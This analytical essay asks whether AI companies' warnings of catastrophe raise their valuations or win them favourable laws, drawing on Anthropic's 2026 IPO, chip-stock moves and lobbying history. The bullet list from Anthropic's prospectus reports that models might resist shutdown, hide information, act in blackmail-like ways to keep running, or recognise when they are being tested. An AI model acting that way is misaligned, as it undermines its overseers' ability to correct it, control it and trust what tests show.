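METR also spent eleven weeks examining whether AI is speeding up its own development at Anthropic, the process I. J. Good described in 1965. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the speedup, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The actual pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration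 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Anthropic said the details could help its competitors.

Fast progress in AI shouldn't raise the odds that the warnings are right by much, because we would expect it whether AI were about to become dangerous or only extremely useful. It is mainly evidence against the view that dangerous systems are many decades away.

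METR's judgment of the present danger is more reassuring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of its safeguards or training. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not redact any of it.

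Skeptics can fairly cite this finding against anyone who says that today's models are about to kill us. It is much weaker evidence about next year's models, because the factor keeping the risk low is also the one changing fastest. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, also concluded that the models of July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

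## Whether warnings raise the value of AI companies

If warnings raise the value of AI companies, a company's valuation should rise after its executives warn of catastrophe, or at least rise more than it otherwise would have. Companies that warn often should be worth more than similar companies that don't, and some investors should mention the danger when they explain why they invested.

The prediction also depends on what the executives say. An investor may hear "our product is dangerously powerful" as a boast, which could raise the company's valuation. "The industry should slow down" could lower the valuation, because an investor who takes it seriously should expect lower spending and sales for a while. Critics who say that fear sells usually have the first kind of statement in mind, but by September 2026 executives were making both.

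A slowdown wouldn't hurt every company equally. Chipmakers would lose sales if AI companies trained fewer models. A company that already has a leading model could keep selling it, spend less on the next one, and worry less about a rival overtaking it. Chipmakers' shares could therefore fall after an AI company calls for a slowdown, even if that company becomes more valuable.

### The sell-off of September 14, 2026

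On Saturday, September 12, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier," an essay urging the whole industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes his view that even one or two extra years, if researchers used them well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Amodei also wrote that within six to 12 months AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet and doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed, and Altman added that OpenAI would not go public in 2026.

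Shares in AI companies and their suppliers fell around the world on Monday. Nvidia fell about 3 percent, to $210.96, AMD 4 percent and Intel 6 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*. SoftBank, a Japanese company that owns a large stake in OpenAI, fell 11 percent. Some losses had been bigger earlier in the day. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm* reported the Philadelphia chip index down 6 percent, AMD down 5.6 percent and SoftBank down as much as 13.2 percent.

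The stocks that fell furthest were mostly those of companies that depend on the construction of new data centers. Lam Research, which makes equipment for chip factories, fell 8 percent, and Bloom Energy, which sells power systems, fell 8.9 percent. Meta and Amazon, which buy chips and could save money by buying fewer, fell by less than 2 percent. This pattern roughly fits a fear that spending would slow, whereas a new fear of extinction would have given investors no reason to prefer Amazon to Lam Research.

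### Nvidia's abnormal return

A share can fall because of news about the company or because the whole market is falling. To separate the two, economists calculate an abnormal return, the part of a share's price change that the movement of the whole market does not explain:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement

On September 14, Nvidia fell 3.3 percent and an index fund, used here to represent the whole market, fell 0.5 percent. The simplest method assumes that Nvidia would otherwise have moved exactly as the fund did. Under that assumption, Nvidia's abnormal return was −3.3 − (−0.5), or −2.8 percentage points.

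That assumption is crude, because Nvidia's shares tend to swing more than the market. If they normally move 2 percent for every 1 percent move in the market, we would have expected them to fall 1 percent that day, which shrinks the abnormal return to −2.3 percentage points. The estimate could also be too small. AI companies make up much of the American stock market, so the essay may have caused some of the market's fall, and subtracting that fall removes part of the effect we want to measure.

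Even an abnormal return of −2.8 points may not mean much, because share prices move on days without any news. Suppose Nvidia's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2 points. A move of at least 2.8 points, up or down, would then happen on about one trading day in six. Shares in related companies across three continents fell on the same day, which is better evidence that investors were reacting to the weekend's news. But shares in one industry usually move together, so we can't count each fall as a separate confirmation.

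We can also estimate how seriously investors took the idea of a slowdown. If a real slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by 30 percent, an abnormal fall of 2.8 points implies that investors thought one had become about 9 percentage points more likely (2.8 ÷ 30). The 30 percent is only an assumption, but a modest change in expectations fits what analysts were saying. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that there would be no material slowdown, and Deutsche Bank found it hard to imagine companies stepping back while their rivals pushed ahead. The analysts had some reason for doubt, since Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after publishing the essay.

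Investors had other worries that Monday. Interest rates on bonds had reached their highest levels in years, and AI companies were borrowing heavily. Some also relied on circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. These worries may have caused part of the fall, and they help explain why a call to slow down could do so much damage. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the bank Swissquote, pointed out that companies would still owe their rent, power bills and debts if growth slowed.

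The more serious limitation is that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares. The fall in other companies' shares after the essay is evidence against the idea that any alarm from an AI executive lifts the whole industry, but it can't show whether Anthropic became more or less valuable. SoftBank's share price is the closest substitute for an OpenAI share price, but Altman's decision about the IPO was itself bad news for SoftBank, which could otherwise have expected a chance to sell some of its OpenAI shares.

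Michael Burry, the investor who became famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, called the warnings "hype and puffery" and a cover for slowing growth. On this view, executives talk about danger to excuse bad news rather than to raise their companies' value. Growth at Anthropic had slowed. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026 but rose by 45 percent in the third, to $16.8 billion, though few companies would feel they needed to excuse growth that fast.

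### OpenAI's postponed IPO

OpenAI had confidentially filed for an IPO in June. In September Altman told Fortune that it was an "ill-advised moment" for one, citing safety concerns. He chose not to sell shares in the week after Coxon's resignation, which would have been a good time to do so if warnings about AI make investors pay more.

Altman's decision to delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to wait. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* notes that OpenAI's losses deepened in the second quarter, when Anthropic made a small operating profit. Anthropic had also overtaken OpenAI in valuation. A company that expected its share sale to disappoint would welcome a more principled reason to delay. Altman's explanation does have some support. Later that month, OpenAI held back a new model after it did badly in safety tests, according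 to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Whatever its reason for waiting, OpenAI did not use the alarm to sell shares to the public.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic submitted a draft of its prospectus to regulators on June 1 and published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus, on October 26. The filing has 335 pages, and 93 of them are about risk factors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI and went public in June, devoted 38 pages to risk factors.

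Many of Anthropic's risks are ones that any company might list, such as losing important staff or a big customer. Others are very unusual:

- Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," especially if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or let it act with little supervision.
- Models might resist being shut down, hide information, or behave in ways resembling blackmail to keep themselves running.
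- Models may recognize when they are being tested, which limits how well Anthropic can judge whether they are safe.
- AI that helps to build AI could advance faster than Anthropic can evaluate it.
- An accident at another company could lead to a public backlash and new laws that hurt Anthropic too.
- A catastrophe could be too large for any insurer, and possibly for all insurers together.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and reduce the value of ordinary shares. Its seven founders jointly control a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters.

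Wang and Soni (2026) found in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* that few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their technology might cause human extinction. Securities law explains most of Anthropic's warning, so the warning doesn't prove either sincerity or salesmanship.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an IPO can sue if the registration statement left out an important fact it should have contained. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Suppose Anthropic had not disclosed the danger of its models, and a serious accident then cut its share price from $83 to $60. Buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion for the 980 million shares Anthropic sold. Including a paragraph about the danger costs almost nothing by comparison. The U.S. Supreme Court has held that the importance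 of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size, so lawyers would want to mention even a small chance of an enormous disaster.

Anthropic had a further reason to include the warning. The State of AI pointed out before the filing that Evan Hubinger, one of Anthropic's senior safety researchers, had made public statements that would contradict the company if it played down the risk.

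In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company played down the danger of AI "quite a lot" in its filing, rather than warning about it more than the law required. He found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated the problem of controlling AI as mostly routine. Six weeks before the filing, Amodei had asked the world to slow down. According to Mowshowitz, the company said in the filing that it wouldn't slow down alone, and that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI.

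This weakens the marketing argument. A prospectus is the one document written specifically for people deciding whether to buy the shares, so if talk of extinction attracted them, we would expect Anthropic to emphasize it there. In the hopeful part of the filing, the company instead estimated that the work done by the world's office workers and other "knowledge workers" in 2025 was worth $40 trillion, and suggested that this was the size of the opportunity. Like the job-loss warnings that Clea Bourne connected to fear of missing out, this estimate gives investors a reason to buy without mentioning extinction.

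The filing does include some of the boasting that critics complain about. In a letter to shareholders, the founders wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good." Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* suggests that the combination of enormous risk and potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. Anthropic said it believed the market would reward companies for making AI safe, but admitted that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. A reputation for safety is worth more if customers think the product could be dangerous, so the company may benefit indirectly from the warnings.

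But warnings can also cost AI companies money. A coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If an executive has spent years warning of such harm, it is easier to prove that the company knew about the danger. Governments may also take the warnings at face value. In June, soon after the draft filing, Anthropic had to send senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control. Fortune (2026) quoted an analyst, David Linthicum, who said there was definitely regulatory risk for anyone investing in the company's shares.

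### The price of Anthropic's shares

Anthropic first expected to sell its shares at $70 to $78 each, but on November 18 it set the price at $83. The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available, and around half of the institutions that applied received none, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

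Anthropic's shares closed 17 percent above their offer price on a day when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 2 percent. The 19-point difference is not an abnormal return, because the offer price was not a market price. Banks usually set it below what they think investors would pay, so that the shares sell out and rise on the first day. Anthropic's first-day rise was close to the average for American IPOs since 1980, which is about 19 percent according to Jay Ritter, an economist at the University of Florida.

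The sale shows that investors tolerated the warnings. They paid $83 even though all of them could have read the 93 pages of risks, and few people who follow the stock market can have missed the events of September. But we don't know whether the warnings raised the price, because investors might have paid $70 or $100 for the same company if its executives had never mentioned catastrophe.

Investors could even have believed the warnings and still paid full price. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone. If it does, Anthropic's shares will be worthless to them, but so will government bonds, gold and their house. The risk gives them no reason to prefer any of these to Anthropic, so they can rationally ignore it when choosing what to buy. Mowshowitz makes the same point about the company's own securities, noting that the stock and the bond "perform identically"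 if AI kills everyone.

That reasoning doesn't cover smaller disasters. An accident that led governments to restrict frontier AI would hurt Anthropic's shareholders much more than people who own farmland, so the risk of one should lower the share price. Investors and analysts who discussed the dangers in public mostly treated them as bad for the shares. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, for example, worried about what misbehaving models would mean for Anthropic's ability to grow. If danger attracts investors, it should be possible to find some who say so.

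### Revenue as a rival explanation

Anthropic's sales growth is a much simpler explanation for its valuation. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Investors will usually pay far more for a company whose revenue has grown thirteenfold in a year, whether or not its chief executive warns of catastrophe.

A valuation equals revenue multiplied by what investors pay for each dollar of revenue, so we can check how much of the increase came from each. In May 2026 Anthropic was worth $965 billion and said its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, a ratio of 20.5, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). At the close of its first trading day it was worth about $1.75 trillion, counting all the shares that people had a right to receive. Subtracting the $107.3 billion in cash it had just raised from the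 IPO and an accompanying private share sale leaves about $1.64 trillion. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, comes to $67.2 billion a year.

| | May 2026 | November 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation without the IPO-related cash | $965 billion | $1,643 billion | 70% |
| Revenue at an annual rate | $47 billion | $67.2 billion | 43% |
| Valuation per dollar of revenue | $20.50 | $24.40 | 19% |

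Revenue growth accounts for most of the increase. Warnings about AI could explain some of the other 19 percent, which built up while those warnings were the loudest in the industry's history. Other causes would also account for part of it, including the company's first operating profit and investors' ability to sell listed shares at any time. The 19 percent is probably also too high, because a quarter's average revenue understates how fast a growing company is earning by the end of the quarter.

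Critics can object that revenue isn't a rival explanation, since the warnings may have brought in the customers. The quarterly figures don't settle this. Revenue grew fastest in the second quarter, which began with Anthropic's announcement that Mythos was too dangerous to release. It grew more slowly in the third, which included the employees' letter, the news of models breaking into real computer systems, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Mowshowitz attributes the slower quarter to customers disliking some of Anthropic's new models and being impressed by OpenAI's. The success of Claude Code, a programming tool, is likewise a more obvious reason for the earlier growth than fear, since programmers can tell within an afternoon whether such a tool works.

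### Warnings, hopeful essays and funding rounds

Critics often point out that a company's executives issued a warning shortly before it raised money. To test whether the two are connected, we also have to look at what happened after the same executives made optimistic statements.

| Date | Statement | Kind | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman and Amodei sign the extinction statement | Danger | Amazon agrees to invest in Anthropic four months later |
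| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes a safety policy that could require it to pause | Danger, with a promise | Amazon agrees to invest in Anthropic six days later, and Google does so the next month |
| September 2024 | Altman's essay on AI's future does not mention extinction | Hopeful | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion nine days later |
| October 2024 | Amodei publishes a long, hopeful essay | Hopeful | Amazon invests another $4 billion in Anthropic six weeks later |
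| May 2025 | Amodei says AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | Danger (jobs) | Anthropic raises $13 billion at $183 billion three months later |
| June 2025 | Altman publishes "The Gentle Singularity" | Hopeful | Investors buy OpenAI shares at a valuation of $500 billion four months later |
| September 2025 | Amodei puts the chance of AI going very badly at 25 percent | Danger | Microsoft and Nvidia agree to invest in Anthropic at about $350 billion two months later |
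| January 2026 | Amodei publishes "The Adolescence of Technology" | Danger | Anthropic raises $30 billion at $380 billion 17 days later |
| April 2026 | Anthropic withholds Mythos | Danger | Anthropic raises $65 billion at $965 billion seven weeks later |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro favor slowing or pausing frontier AI | Slow down | Anthropic goes public five months later |
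| September 2026 | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Slow down | Chip shares fall. OpenAI postpones its IPO, and Anthropic goes public ten weeks later |

New investment came about as soon after the hopeful essays as after the warnings. The shortest gap was six days, after Anthropic published its 2023 safety policy, and the next shortest was nine days, after Altman published an essay that didn't mention extinction.

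These companies also raised money so often that a warning could easily come shortly before a deal by chance. Anthropic closed or announced large deals in March, September and November 2025, and in February and May 2026. If Amodei had published an essay on a randomly chosen day between the first and last of these deals, there would have been a 53 percent chance of another deal within 60 days.

In some cases the deal was under way before the warning. The New Republic treated Amodei's essay of January 2026 as a pitch for the $30 billion that Anthropic raised soon afterward. But Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) shows that a private funding round valuing the company at $300 billion was in progress by December 3, almost two months before the essay. Amodei could still have timed the essay to help close the deal, but it can't have prompted the investors to start negotiating.

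Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't support the marketing argument much either. Altman said far less than Amodei about extinction in 2024 and 2025, yet OpenAI was worth more than Anthropic throughout those years. tportal's *AI div spreman za izlazak na burzu?* put OpenAI at about $500 billion in October 2025 and Anthropic at about $350 billion a month later. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic moved ahead only in May 2026, after its revenue had risen sharply.

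Anthropic also provided a rough test of whether investors pay for the appearance of caution. The company was worth around $4 billion when it promised in 2023 to pause under certain conditions, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. At the first funding round after it dropped that promise in February 2026, investors valued it at two and a half times as much as before. They evidently didn't mind the change, and some may have been pleased, since a promise to stop selling new models may not be good for shareholders.

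The table shows that the coincidences critics cite are weak evidence, because we would expect to see them even if investors ignored everything the executives wrote. It can't rule out a small effect, though. It has 11 rows, the choice of statements involves judgment, and valuations were rising so fast that almost any event would appear to have helped.

### Are AI risks priced in American shares?

There are few funding rounds to study, but researchers can instead study thousands of listed companies over many years. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) tests whether investors demand extra return for holding shares that are sensitive to news about AI's risks.

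Investors "price" a risk when they demand a higher average return for taking it. For example, some shares do badly whenever the economy does, which is when people most need money. Investors will hold these shares only if they are cheap enough to earn more on average. Investors don't demand extra return for a risk that affects only one company, because they can protect themselves by owning shares in many companies.

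Yanhui Shen began with 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained at least one word about AI and one about risk. A computer program sorted them into 18 topics according to which words appeared together, and Shen dropped four topics that had little to do with AI's risks. She then matched the other 14 to a list of seven kinds of AI risk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Only four kinds had matching topics: privacy and security, misinformation, misuse by malicious people, and harm to society or the environment. For each kind, she calculated the amount of news every day and how strongly each company's shares moved when that amount changed unexpectedly. She then tested whether the most sensitive shares earned different returns afterward.

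Only misinformation gave a consistent result. After adjusting for other known influences, the shares most sensitive to it earned 0.49 to 0.57 percent a month more than the least sensitive, or between 6 and 7 percent a year. The result held in all 30 versions of one of her main tests.

Shen may have measured something other than misinformation, however. Her measure came from about a third of a single topic, and its peaks mostly coincided with news about AI policy, such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act and American executive orders. Shen suggests that investors learn from such news what the rules will be, and that the most sensitive companies do well when the rules become clearer. If she is right, investors were reacting more to governments than to false information.

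The study provides almost no evidence about how investors respond to warnings of extinction. Warnings about losing control of AI belong to a category that the MIT list calls "AI system safety, failures, and limitations," and none of the study's 14 topics matched it. Shen's articles included some about extinction, among them one on the fears of a "godfather of AI," but the category had no daily measure, so she could not test it. The study therefore does not show that investors don't care about extinction.

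The study's data also end in December 2025, before the September sell-off and before Anthropic had listed shares. Even a perfect version of it could show only that companies exposed to a risk earn higher returns, not that a chief executive who talks about the risk makes the company more valuable.

Another study from September 2026 is more useful for judging the idea that danger implies capability. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured how closely companies' share prices followed growth in people's use of AI. Over the five days around a leading company's release of a new model, the shares that followed this growth most closely beat those that followed it least by 1.7 percent. After standard adjustments, the gap was 0.9 percent and the evidence for it was weaker. Releases by less advanced developers had a smaller effect.

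Investors do seem to respond when AI becomes more capable. This supports half of the mechanism, since a warning that convinced them a model was unusually capable might have a similar effect. But companies release models far more often than they call them too dangerous to sell, and a release lets investors judge the product for themselves. The study didn't separate releases that came with warnings from those that didn't, so it can't show whether a warning adds to investors' response.

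### Evidence that would settle the question

Anthropic's IPO has made a proper test possible, because its shares now have a price every trading day. Researchers could write down in advance which statements count as warnings of danger and which as calls to slow down, then calculate Anthropic's abnormal return after each. They would have to exclude days on which the company also reported earnings or released a model. Statements by people who resign without notice would be especially helpful, because the company can't choose when those statements are made.

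Shares in a young company jump around a lot, which would make a small effect hard for this test to detect. If Anthropic's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, researchers would need about 125 warnings to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 1 percentage point, but only about 14 for an effect of 3 points. We may therefore know within a year or two whether warnings move the shares a lot, but a small effect could go undetected for much longer.

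Experiments would be faster. Researchers could give professional investors the same financial accounts for an imaginary AI company, add a warning about extinction to half of the copies and a call for a slowdown to some of the others, and ask everyone what they would pay for the company. Their answers may differ from what they would do with their own money, but the experiment would separate the effect of the warning from the effect of revenue, which real market prices never do.

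Private documents would be better evidence of what the companies intend. If executives recommended talking about extinction to raise their company's value, whether in slides for investors or in messages to each other, the stronger versions of the marketing argument would be true of that company, even if the tactic failed. The lawsuit against Anthropic and other developers could reveal such documents.

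Bets on the site Polymarket may already provide some evidence about the September essay's effect. People there had been betting on how much Anthropic would be worth at the end of its first day on the market. On September 6, according to AllMind, the price implied about a 60 percent chance that it would be at least $2 trillion. The trading records for the weekend of September 12 would show whether bettors raised or lowered their estimate after reading that Amodei wanted to slow down.

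## Whether warnings win AI companies favourable laws

Warnings could also make AI companies money by winning them favourable laws. A company that persuades a government to adopt rules its rivals can't afford to follow will profit even if investors ignore its executives' warnings about extinction. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

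Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could enter the American airline business and in 40 years never approved a new major carrier.

Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* discusses Upton Sinclair's 1906 novel *The Jungle*. Its account of Chicago's meatpacking plants disgusted the public, and Congress passed a meat inspection law within months. The largest packers already supported federal inspection, which had helped them sell meat in Europe since 1891. They fought mainly over who would pay for the inspectors, and the Treasury kept paying. Their smaller competitors now had to meet the federal requirements. The big packers therefore gained from Sinclair's warning, but investigators whom President Theodore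 Roosevelt sent to Chicago confirmed that much of it was true.

Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, which Thierer applied to technology panics, explains how such laws pass. Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, argued in 1983 that a rule is likely to last when both believers and profiteers want it. With bans on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote yes, and the bootleggers could quietly support the politicians who did. The two groups never have to meet, and they care about different details. A bootlegger wants the ban to cover selling alcohol but not drinking it, and wants the police to enforce it loosely. The details of a rule are therefore better evidence of whom it serves than the speeches in its favor.

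### How safety rules could shut out rivals

Many safety rules impose fixed costs, which a company pays whatever its size. Suppose tests, audits and lawyers cost $20 million a year. That would be 0.03 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue of about $67 billion, but 40 percent of the revenue of a start-up with annual sales of $50 million.

Lawmakers can avoid this problem by exempting small companies. The regulatory framework Anthropic published in June 2026 covers only models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and whose developers either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House that July, sets its training threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case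 for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The start-up in the example would almost certainly be exempt from both.

Anthropic wants the government to review the thresholds every year and eventually base them on what a model can do, according to The Decoder, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power as methods improve. This makes sense as safety policy, but it means a small company can't be sure it will stay exempt. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when its competitors' models can reach the market.

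Exemptions for small companies don't help large developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. These developers can't recall a published model, so they couldn't obey an order to withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. Townhall names Meta as the competitor with most to lose, and says its open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. In November 2025 Yann LeCun, then still at Meta, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies "so that open source models are regulated out of existence."

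Sacks mainly objects to delay. In August 2026 he called a proposed body for testing models before release "a DMV for AI," after the offices where Americans wait for driver's licenses. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that the largest companies can afford many lawyers and will end up writing the rules. He called Amodei's proposals "Skynet with a press office," according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

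If these critics are right, we would expect the companies that warn of catastrophe to have been asking since 2023 for strict rules that only they could meet.

### From Altman's licenses to California's SB 53

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable models and revoke the licenses of companies that broke its safety standards. Licensing can keep out competitors, as when the Civil Aeronautics Board used it to block new airlines. But six days later OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a high capability threshold without licenses or audits, which would have exempted most of its smaller rivals.

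In Europe, where lawmakers were much closer to passing a law, OpenAI asked for less regulation. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied officials working on the European Union's AI Act. Some drafts would have treated general-purpose models as high-risk, which brings extra duties such as testing and record-keeping. OpenAI argued in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, and the version that the European Parliament approved did not treat general-purpose models that way. Altman also said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the law, though he soon took that back. Two years later he told US senators that requiring government approval to release a model would be disastrous.

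AI companies disagreed in 2024 about California's SB 1047, a bill covering developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. These developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire auditors and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, even though the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI a year earlier. Anthropic asked lawmakers to weaken it, partly by limiting the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After lawmakers made many of the changes, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, which would have covered his own company, xAI. Newsom vetoed it.

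In 2025 California tried again with SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but OpenAI did not and urged Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements instead. The law changed little for Anthropic, which already published most of what SB 53 requires, but it made Anthropic's rivals do the same. This partly fits the capture theory, although those rivals were Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI rather than start-ups.

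The companies also disagreed that year about whether states should regulate AI. OpenAI asked the Trump administration in March for relief from state laws. When Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, Amodei objected publicly and asked for a national rule requiring developers to disclose how they test their models, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

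### Money in the 2026 elections

Most of the large sums that AI companies and their investors are known to have put into the 2026 elections went to opponents of strict regulation. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Meta put $65 million into its own political effort and then took back $25 million. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz reads the withdrawal as a sign that the politics had changed.

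On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Leading the Future and Meta together had about eight times that amount, even after Meta's withdrawal, although other donors also funded campaigns for regulation.

If the industry were using warnings to get laws it wanted, we would expect most of this money to support safety laws. The spending is good evidence against an industry-wide plan of this kind, but weaker evidence that Anthropic has no such plan, since it might expect to gain from rules its competitors would oppose.

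When fewer people were worried about AI, OpenAI opposed laws that would bind it, but it began to support such laws as public alarm grew. On September 9, 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI published an essay by its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane. According to Malone News, Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules, endorsed four California bills and wrote that the company intended to use the "policy window." Critics can fairly call this opportunism, but Lehane was using the alarm to support rules that OpenAI itself would have to follow.

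### Anthropic's framework and its leaked bill

Anthropic's June framework went further than President Trump's executive order on AI. Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but that regulators' power needed limits.

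In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to lawmakers. The draft was weaker than the framework in several ways. Amodei then asked for much more in an essay on November 30.

| | June framework | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State laws** | Congress should override them only with an equally strong or stronger federal system | Would override frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | States could go further than federal law in most areas |
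| **Outside evaluators** | No financial ties to the developer, and a system to stop companies from choosing lenient ones | Could certify themselves, and developers could pay them | Government agencies or evaluators that the government approves |
| **Power to stop a model** | Government could block release | Only a federal judge, for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Authorities could block training, internal use or release |

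In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill might have made it harder to stop a dangerous model. A court would have had to consider how an order would hurt the developer and its users, but not the harm of leaving the model alone. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or defined what counts as safe. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

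Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted and that its wording on state laws needed revision. He pointed out that the draft would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, and that the figures of $1 billion and 50 people came from California law. But that law, SB 53, uses the figures to define the risks developers must plan for. Anthropic's draft used them as a condition for stopping a model, where a high threshold protects the developer much more.

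The draft is the best evidence that Anthropic's commercial interests shape what it asks for, but it doesn't fit Sacks's version of the argument, in which a company uses fear to win heavy regulation that crushes small rivals. Anthropic's warnings became more alarming between June and October, while the bill it offered lawmakers became lighter. Anthropic also had a particular reason to want limits on the government, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

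### Permission to slow down together

Amodei's request in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, looks more like regulatory capture. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so the companies could discuss joint limits, and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

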